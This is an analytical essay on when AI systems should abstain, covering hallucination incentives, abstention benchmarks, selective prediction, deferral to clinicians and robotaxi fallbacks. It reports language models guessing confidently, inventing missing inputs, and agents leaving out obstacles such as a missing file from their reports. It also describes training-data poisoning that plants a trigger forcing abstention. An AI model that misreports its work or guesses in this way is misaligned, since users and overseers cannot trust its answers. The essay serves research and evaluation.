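OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models produce such plausible false statements, known as hallucinations, because training and testing reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument with new experiments.

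The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in this text appear only once. The share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Turing. So about a fifth of the birthdays the model has to complete will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, the error rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once, even if the training text contains no errors.

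Their more general proof turns the language model into a classifier, which labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid texts, and half consists of errors chosen at random from those E. Each error it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces that error with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as often. A similar calculation covers valid texts it wrongly rejects. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate is therefore at least twice the classifier's, so writing only valid text is harder than telling valid text from errors.

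Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because pretraining teaches a model to match the overall frequencies in its text. A model that abstained whenever it lacked a fact would write "I don't know" more often than the text does. Later training can and should break this match, but most tests give developers no incentive to do so. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives even a little credit for admitting uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, abstaining may get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

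Two OpenAI models illustrate how this affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues gave them the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, with these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess (last row), its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. By abstaining, it had therefore lost about one correct answer for every ten wrong answers it avoided.

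### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above 0 only if p is above 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In general, a penalty of L means that a model should answer only if its confidence is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets this confidence target at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

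The arithmetic is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.25. The new step is to tell the model the rule, so that it can guess in an exam and abstain when an error would have serious consequences.

To see how the scoring affects developers, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. They tested it in February 2026 on SimpleQA with four models from leading companies. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers and non-answers are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about two points.

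| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers for every model, up to 13 points for Grok, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

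Newer models have since overtaken these four, but the results show a weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. The models abstained more when the announced penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index by Jackson and colleagues that also deducts one point for each wrong answer. Only 3 of its 36 models scored above zero.

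Web search and better models reduce the number of questions a model can't answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing at those. Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy can't replace penalizing wrong answers. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it still gives users only wrong answers.

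Other limits are harder to address, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some of them. People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. An open rubric tests whether a model adapts to stated stakes, but not whether it can infer unstated ones, such as that a question about an elevator's load limit calls for more caution than one about an acronym. It also sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstained, with no category for a hedged answer such as "my guess would be 1987".

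The claim about developers' incentives has weaker support than the arithmetic. The experiment establishes that accuracy tests penalize abstention, but not that developers choose their models accordingly. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being told to. Ravikumar points out that new scoring rules would change how developers rank finished models, but would affect training only where a benchmark also supplies the training data. He considers the reform necessary but not sufficient.

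### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the test measures only how a model responds when it doesn't know that answer. AbstentionBench covers questions that a model should decline however much it knows. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those where abstaining is sometimes right, and added new ones for a total of 20. These contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some are about things nobody knows, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others are about events after the model's training, omit a necessary detail, or don't make clear what the user wants.

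Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. A problem that gives the price of a pen and the number of pens Maria buys might become just "How much does Maria pay?"

The benchmark uses another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether a reply counts as an abstention, with a "yes" or "no" output. This judge agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies. The benchmark defines abstention broadly, to include expressing uncertainty, adding caveats and answering only part of a question. A reply such as "Probably 100 milligrams, but check her weight" could count, even though an owner might act on the figure. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still give replies that readers take for answers.

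The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. It varied from almost 100% on a collection of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a collection of medical questions. Average recall hardly changed with model size across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. They found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made the models more accurate. Letting the reasoning models think for longer also improved their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. For OpenAI's o1, longer thinking gave mixed results.

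Reasoning models often invented the missing information. For the dog, a model might assume a weight of 20 kilograms and correctly calculate a dose of 100 milligrams. A confidence target of 0.75 doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the model may assign almost full confidence to the calculation without accounting for the assumed weight. The skin-disease model has a similar flaw, since it calculates its probabilities as if every photograph showed one of its five diseases.

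The 24% average comes from only two pairs of open models, both now old, and Kirichenko and colleagues had checked their judge on replies from models without this kind of training. Their tests of the model Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training are better evidence about the cause. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, in which the model learned from example replies and from preferences between replies. It got worse after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Kalai and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this, since this kind of reward gives nothing for abstaining.

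The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't, which suggests that a builder could use that signal. Doubts in the written reasoning are a less reliable guide, because they also appear when the model answers correctly. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it counted more answerable questions as declined. Instructions that described when to abstain worked better, raising recall without a significant increase in wrongly declined questions.

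A system can also examine the evidence for an answer directly. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used a language model to split a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model judged whether any sentence in the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The system labelled a claim supported only if the evidence supported every critical condition, and refuted if the evidence contradicted any of them. Otherwise it reported that there was not enough information. Separately, it abstained if its confidence was low. An abstention makes no claim, unlike a report of insufficient information, which is an answer and is wrong if the evidence was sufficient.

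Across six models, withholding low-confidence results substantially reduced errors, but the system can still answer a yes-or-no question confidently when essential evidence is missing. It answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one of the question's conditions and contradicts none, and it takes its confidence from the condition with the clearest evidence. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children, and the evidence supports that the drug lowers blood pressure, with a score of 0.95, but doesn't cover children. The system would answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.95.

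### Withholding answers after the model writes them

The simplest way to make a language model abstain is to leave it unchanged and withhold answers with a high uncertainty score. One such score, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If nine out of ten answers agree, the score is low.

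Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, cap the error rate among the answers given by calibrating a threshold for any such score on held-out questions, as builders do for classifiers. If no threshold meets the cap, their method reports this, which is useful because the builder then knows not to deploy the model under that cap.

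As before, the guarantee depends on fixing the thresholds in advance and dividing the permitted probability of failure among them. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm does neither. Suppose 10 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the permitted probability of failure is 5%, and there are 100 thresholds. The simpler of their two upper bounds on the error rate is then 10.7% if the 5% is divided among the thresholds and 7.5% if it isn't. If the error rate is capped at 10%, the printed algorithm would accept a threshold that the theorem doesn't support.

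If all the calibration questions had answers, the cap also doesn't limit how often the model will name a dose for a dog of unknown weight.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can instead train the model to decide when to abstain. The R-Tuning method does this with example questions labelled "I don't know". TruthRL gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained in these ways often have lower error rates than models that rely on a threshold, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are better at deciding when to abstain.

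In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the possible causes. They compared methods at the same coverage c, starting from the same model. If that model has an error rate of r₀ when it answers everything, the selective risk of each method is

r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here A is the number of answers that training changed from wrong to right, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model would have got wrong.

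A model trained to abstain can have a lower selective risk than the original model with a threshold, even if it is no better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and each method abstains on 30. The threshold withholds 24 wrong answers, which leaves 16 errors in the other 70 answers, a selective risk of 22.9%. The trained model also abstains on 24 questions that the original model got wrong. But among the 70 questions it answers, it gets 6 right that the original model got wrong and 2 wrong that the original model got right. That leaves 12 errors, a selective risk of 17.1%.

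Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they tested three models on three collections of factual questions. When a threshold on a basic confidence score determined which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. The figure was 85% with semantic entropy and 84% with TruthRL, so about one in six abstentions under these two methods still replaced an answer that would have been correct. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which contributed about 5 percentage points on average.

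Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training a model only for accuracy and then adding a confidence threshold. They estimated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. At the same coverage, this method's selective risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two. Coverage is also easier to adjust with a threshold. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

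Training for accuracy often made a model's own confidence scores less informative, so a builder has to refit the probe afterwards. The experiments also used only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and questions that have answers. Better answering can't reduce errors on questions with no correct answer, so a selector has to detect those questions reliably. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy training penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. If this training weakens abstention, as the last stage of Tülu's training did, the threshold alone has to filter out every unanswerable question.

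### Stopping midway through reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it finishes an answer, so waiting until then to withhold the answer wastes computation. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model abstain partway through. As the model writes, a small network uses its internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below the value of abstaining, the model stops and abstains.

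If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75, the model stops when its chance of success falls below 75%. Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates, this rule scores at least as well on average as never abstaining. But it can make the model stop too soon. Suppose the model's current approach has a 50% chance of working, and a few more lines would show whether it works. Under the rule, the model stops immediately and scores 0.75. If it wrote those lines first, it would score 1 half the time and could abstain for 0.75 otherwise, averaging 0.875. When Davidov and colleagues compare the rule with methods that decide at a fixed point, they include a term for this loss. The term disappears if unpromising attempts never recover.

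In tests on hard mathematics problems, stopping midway selected correct answers better than the other methods, but it left most problems unanswered. The model Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90%, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods. Abstaining therefore reduced its correct answers from 16 to about 6 per 100 problems. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, but correct answers per 100 problems fell from 43 to about 9. A user who can easily check answers would do better to see them all.

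Deciding from the question alone whether to abstain saves more computation than stopping midway, because the model doesn't start on the problems it declines. At an abstention rate of 10%, stopping midway saved 63% to 86% as much.

### Agents that leave out an obstacle

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser. It can fail to abstain by attempting something its tools don't allow. Ravikumar describes a test by Yin and colleagues in which an agent has either no tool for a request or only an irrelevant one. Training models to reason made them more likely to call a tool that wasn't available, even when they were trained only on mathematics problems. Instructions helped little, and further training reduced the problem only by making the agents less useful.

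Agents also have to handle incomplete requests, and an agent that stopped at every gap would be of little use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. Filling a gap resembles making up a missing input, such as the dog's weight, so it is safest when the agent states its assumption and the user can correct it.

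OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Such an omission breaks the clause if it leads the user to take a result for an answer when it isn't one. Suppose a manager asks for total sales in three regions, and the file for the northern region is missing. If the agent adds up the other two and reports the result as the total, the manager can't tell this figure from a correct one, much as with a procedure that prints 0 for 3 minus 5. If the agent says that the total excludes the northern region, it has correctly answered a smaller question and said so, which satisfies the clause and helps the manager more than a refusal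 would. If the agent instead found an identical copy of the file elsewhere, the total is correct and not mentioning the missing file does no harm.

The added instructions are worth having because they make omissions rarer, but the clause requires that omissions never happen. The instructions are also part of Codex, not the model, so a company that uses the same model in its own software has to write and test its own instructions.

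A missing file is easier to deal with than a missing fact, because whether a file exists is decidable and the software that runs the agent receives an error when the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist. That software can attach a list of failed operations to every report, even if the model doesn't mention them. The list would still miss problems that produce no error, such as an empty file or a file labeled as this year's that contains last year's figures, and a long list of harmless failures could hide an important one.

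## Deciding what happens after the system abstains

Someone who tries to compute 3 minus 5 on paper can harmlessly stop without writing anything. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres every second while its software works out what to do, and it keeps moving even if the software gives no output.

### A total system around a partial predictor

A partial predictor is acceptable even when some action must follow an abstention, as long as the system around it is total, meaning that it defines an action for every input, including those the selector places outside the domain. The system must also take that action in time. Totality alone is too weak a requirement, because it sets no deadline and any output satisfies it.

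A timer can turn a partial predictor into a total system. Suppose a car's planner has half a second to find a route past an obstacle. The car follows the route if the planner finds one in time and the selector accepts it. If the half second runs out, a separate controller brakes. As with any time limit on a computation, the car will sometimes brake just before the planner would have found a safe route.

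A system like this can fail because the selector lets the predictor keep operating outside its domain, so the fallback never starts, or because the fallback does harm. A stricter selector prevents missed abstentions but makes the car use its fallback more often, which gives the fallback more chances to do harm.

### The minimal risk condition

The standard fallback for a driverless car is a stable stop called the minimal risk condition. California requires it when a car leaves its operational design domain and nobody takes over the driving. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) describes the stop as a way to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss, and lists other reasons for it, including a mechanical breakdown and a failure of the driving system.

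The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, proposed guidance on the new UN rules for automated vehicles explains that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where it should end up. The guidance's examples include stopping in the traffic lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting requirements, observes that a manufacturer need not report a stop in an unsafe place.

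The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at a lower level of automation than its maker claims.

### Cars that kept driving

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

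California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones even after earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo had already recalled about 4,000 cars over 13 such incidents. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo replied that an incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended its freeway rides in other states.

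The fault here was a missed abstention, since the cars carried on where they should have stopped or taken another route. The published accounts do not establish whether the software failed to recognize the closures or recognized them and responded wrongly.

The ban replaces a boundary that the cars could not reliably detect with one that they can. A car has to interpret cones, signs and workers to recognize a work zone, but it can look up a freeway on a map. The ban also rules out freeway trips with no work zone on the route. Potter reports that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

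### Cars that stopped and waited

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. Staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

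*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

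The cars did abstain in this case, but their fallback was harmful, and that was the fault. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the cars could have continued safely. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

Hundreds of cars waiting for advice at once can block a city, even if a two-minute wait by a single car is only a nuisance. Smith noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other. The fallback depended on a member of staff being free and the car being able to reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

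According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management later explained that the company can now message its whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals no longer need to request help. This should prevent the same jam by removing one reason to abstain, but an earthquake might cause the cars to request help all at once for a different reason.

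Crash statistics wouldn't show this problem, because a car can block an ambulance without crashing. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't measure how often its cars block ambulances.

### A car that moved when it should have stayed

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from the reports of an external investigation. The taxi hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. By the time remote staff connected to the car, it was already moving.

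Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and remaining stationary, depending on features such as where the impact occurred. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and a second fallback slowed the car to a stop after detecting that it was not moving normally. Without that fallback, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

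Here too the fallback caused harm, because the taxi dragged her during a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to make the situation safer. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car where it was. Koopman also criticizes the driving before the crash, since the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier driverless taxis for blocking traffic influenced the design. He argues that a short wait for remote help after a collision is worth the disruption. Neither "stop and ask" nor "pull over" is safe in every situation, since the cars in the power cut should have moved instead of waiting for help, and the car in this crash should not have moved until it had help.

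### Fallbacks with domains of their own

Someone could object that requiring a total system only moves the problem. The builder adds a fallback because the predictor works only in some situations, but the same is true of the fallback. For example, pulling over requires a clear kerb and nobody under the car, and remote help requires a connection and a free operator. If every fallback needs another, the builder can never finish adding them.

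The objection is correct about the fallbacks, but the list ends because the car will do something in any case. The last item is whatever the car does when every check has failed, and that action cannot depend on a further check. Totality guarantees that such an action exists, but whether it is acceptable depends on brakes, roads and other traffic, which computability theory does not cover.

A builder can respond by shrinking the domain of the whole system. The car should enter a situation only if its predictor works there and a fallback would work if the predictor stopped working. A car might then wait outside a junction until there is room to leave it, or avoid a long tunnel when its connection is down. The condition can also apply to a fleet, so a company that can answer 70 requests a minute can limit how many cars it sends into a district where the signals may fail.

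This doesn't help with events that happen without warning, such as a person being thrown under the car. For these events, the builder has to choose a default based on poor information, and the best default depends on why the system is abstaining. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still by default until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath. The same default at every dark traffic light would cause another jam like the one in December 2025.

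### Choosing between the model and a person

A clinic has more time than a car, and its usual fallback is a person. This kind of abstention is called deferral. Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as if the person receiving the cases were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that the model should instead learn when to defer by taking account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. If e_M(x) is the chance that the model is wrong about input x, e_H(x) is the chance that the person is wrong, and c is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer when

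e_H(x) + c < e_M(x).

Suppose the skin-disease model receives 100 photographs, of which 80 are routine and 20 are unusual. The clinic may send cases either to a general practitioner or to a skin specialist, whose error rates are as follows:

| Photographs | Model | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 20 unusual | 30% | 40% | 10% |

On its own, the model makes 4 errors on the routine photographs and 6 on the unusual ones, for a total of 10. Deferring the unusual ones to the specialist lowers the total to 6, but deferring them to the general practitioner raises it to 12, because the practitioner gets 8 of the 20 wrong. A selector that uses only the model's confidence would defer the same 20 photographs in both clinics.

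The comparison has to be made case by case, because a person who is less accurate than the model on average may be more accurate on particular inputs. The general practitioner is worse than the model at telling the five diseases apart but can easily recognize a tattoo, which the model is certain to get wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train a network to make this comparison by adding "defer" to its list of labels. On each example, training rewards the correct label, and also rewards "defer" if the person got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each label becomes proportional to the probability that the label is correct, and the output for "defer" becomes proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the person is correct. Suppose the best label has a 0.6 probability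 of being correct and the person has 0.8. The label probabilities sum to 1, so adding the person's 0.8 gives a total of 1.8. Dividing by that total gives outputs of 0.33 for the best label and 0.44 for "defer", so the network defers.

This training needs a record of the person's own answers. If the clinic later hires a different doctor, the record will hold the answers of someone who no longer receives the cases. The estimate of e_H is also learned, so it may be wrong for a photograph unlike any in the record.

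### What the person sees

The formula treats the person's error rate as fixed, but that rate can change with how a case is presented to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022) using wildlife camera photographs. They varied whether people were told the model's prediction and whether they were told that the model had deferred. People were significantly more accurate when they were told about the deferral but not the prediction.

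One plausible explanation is that the model is likely to be wrong on the cases it defers, so its guess is a poor hint, while knowing that it deferred encourages people to look carefully. A builder who estimates e_H from doctors' accuracy in ordinary work may therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about deferred cases. The finding also supports the stricter reading of a non-answer, on which the system should pass the case to a specialist without suggesting a diagnosis. Wildlife photographs are very different from medical cases, though, and trained doctors may treat a model's guess differently.

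*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to rely on clinicians. On breast-screening data from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual practice, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but for only three of the five commercial models tested. These figures come from existing records, so no clinician in the comparison knew that a model had deferred the case.

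Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied a milder arrangement in everyday use in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The software marked scans it classified as clearly normal and left uncertain ones unmarked for radiologists to judge. It also raised an alert if a radiologist passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Among about 461,000 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women for further tests. Alerts appeared for about 1.5% of scans in the software group and led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

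The German study was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to correct for differences between the two groups. Radiologists also continued to read the scans that the software marked as normal. The result is therefore stronger evidence for dividing attention between a model and a person than for letting the model's answer stand alone.

### When referrals exceed capacity

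Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs a day and its specialist can review 100. At first the model defers 80 a day to the specialist. Then the clinic buys a new camera, and the model defers 150. The backlog grows by 50 a day, so after 20 working days 1,000 patients are waiting, which is ten days' work for the specialist. The model may be abstaining as intended, but a patient with melanoma whose photograph is deferred at that point waits two weeks for a diagnosis.

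Delays appear even before referrals reach capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, with arrivals and review times that vary at random, the average time from referral to verdict is

1/(capacity − referrals) working days.

With 80 referrals a day, this is a twentieth of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 95 it is about an hour and a half, and with 99 it is a full day.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but one event can make a system abstain on many inputs at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That may be ample on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. If all 829 cars in the outage area had needed help at the same time, and each request had taken one operator a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. Builders should therefore plan for the worst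 hour as well as the average one.

When the clinic can't review every referral, it can prioritize those where review most reduces the chance of error. Suppose review would cut that chance from 40% to 10% for 50 of the 150 photographs referred each day, and from 15% to 10% for the other 100. Reviewing 100 photographs in order of arrival would prevent about 13 errors a day. Reviewing the 50 harder photographs first, and then 50 of the others, would prevent 17.5.

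The clinic must still decide what to do for another 50 patients. It could give them the model's answer with its 15% chance of error, ask them to wait, or send them elsewhere. If some of their photographs lie outside the domain, giving them the model's answer breaks the clause, so a system that normally follows the clause may break it when the clinic is busy. Emergency services face the same problem as the patients, since they may have to wait for a person to respond. A 2024 California law required companies to provide, by July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

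### Abstention that falls unevenly

A selector can raise average accuracy and still make the system worse for some of the people who use it. Suppose the skin-disease model learned mostly from photographs of light skin, and gives confident wrong answers on dark skin because it relies on colours that mean something different there. It receives 100 photographs from each group:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
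|---|---|---|
| Correct without abstention | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct answers withheld | 11 | 30 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 9 | 10 |
| Correct among those answered | 79 of 80 (99%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Accuracy across both groups rises from 75% to 78%, but accuracy for patients with dark skin falls from 60% to 50%, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 49 percentage points. Patients with dark skin also get twice as many non-answers, so they wait longer if referrals are slow.

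Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this effect in real models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Abstention widened existing accuracy gaps across five image and text datasets, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The problem was worst where models had learned a misleading association, which can make a model confidently wrong about people who don't fit it. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, letting them abstain improved accuracy for all groups. This supports fixing the predictor first more than it supports adjusting the threshold group by group.

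The person who receives the deferred cases can narrow or widen the gap between groups. Madras and colleagues reported that models trained to defer could make the combined decisions of model and person more accurate and fairer, even when the person was biased or inconsistent. A clinic cannot assume this, because if its specialists are also less accurate on dark skin, sending them more photographs of it may leave the gap unchanged. An audit should therefore compare the groups on the final decision and the time taken to reach it, as well as on the model's errors.

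### Provoking abstention on purpose

An attacker who can't make a system answer wrongly may still be able to make it abstain. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which then stopped until someone removed the cones. The cars weren't designed to handle a cone on the bonnet, so stopping was a correct abstention, but anyone with a cone could cause it.

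Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz studied a software version in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023). A certifier checks that no small change to an input would alter the model's prediction. If the check fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback. The researchers assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training data, and by altering 1% of it they trained models to fail the check on images containing a particular mark. Adding that mark made the system abstain on up to 100% of inputs.

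These attacks never violate the clause, since a system that abstains on everything gives no answers outside its domain. But they can defeat the system's purpose by sending all its work to people who have time for only a fraction of it. A builder can limit how many deferrals one sender may cause, or keep a separate queue for emergencies. Making the selector more lenient when abstentions surge is riskier, because attackers could provoke abstentions first and then send the inputs they want answered.

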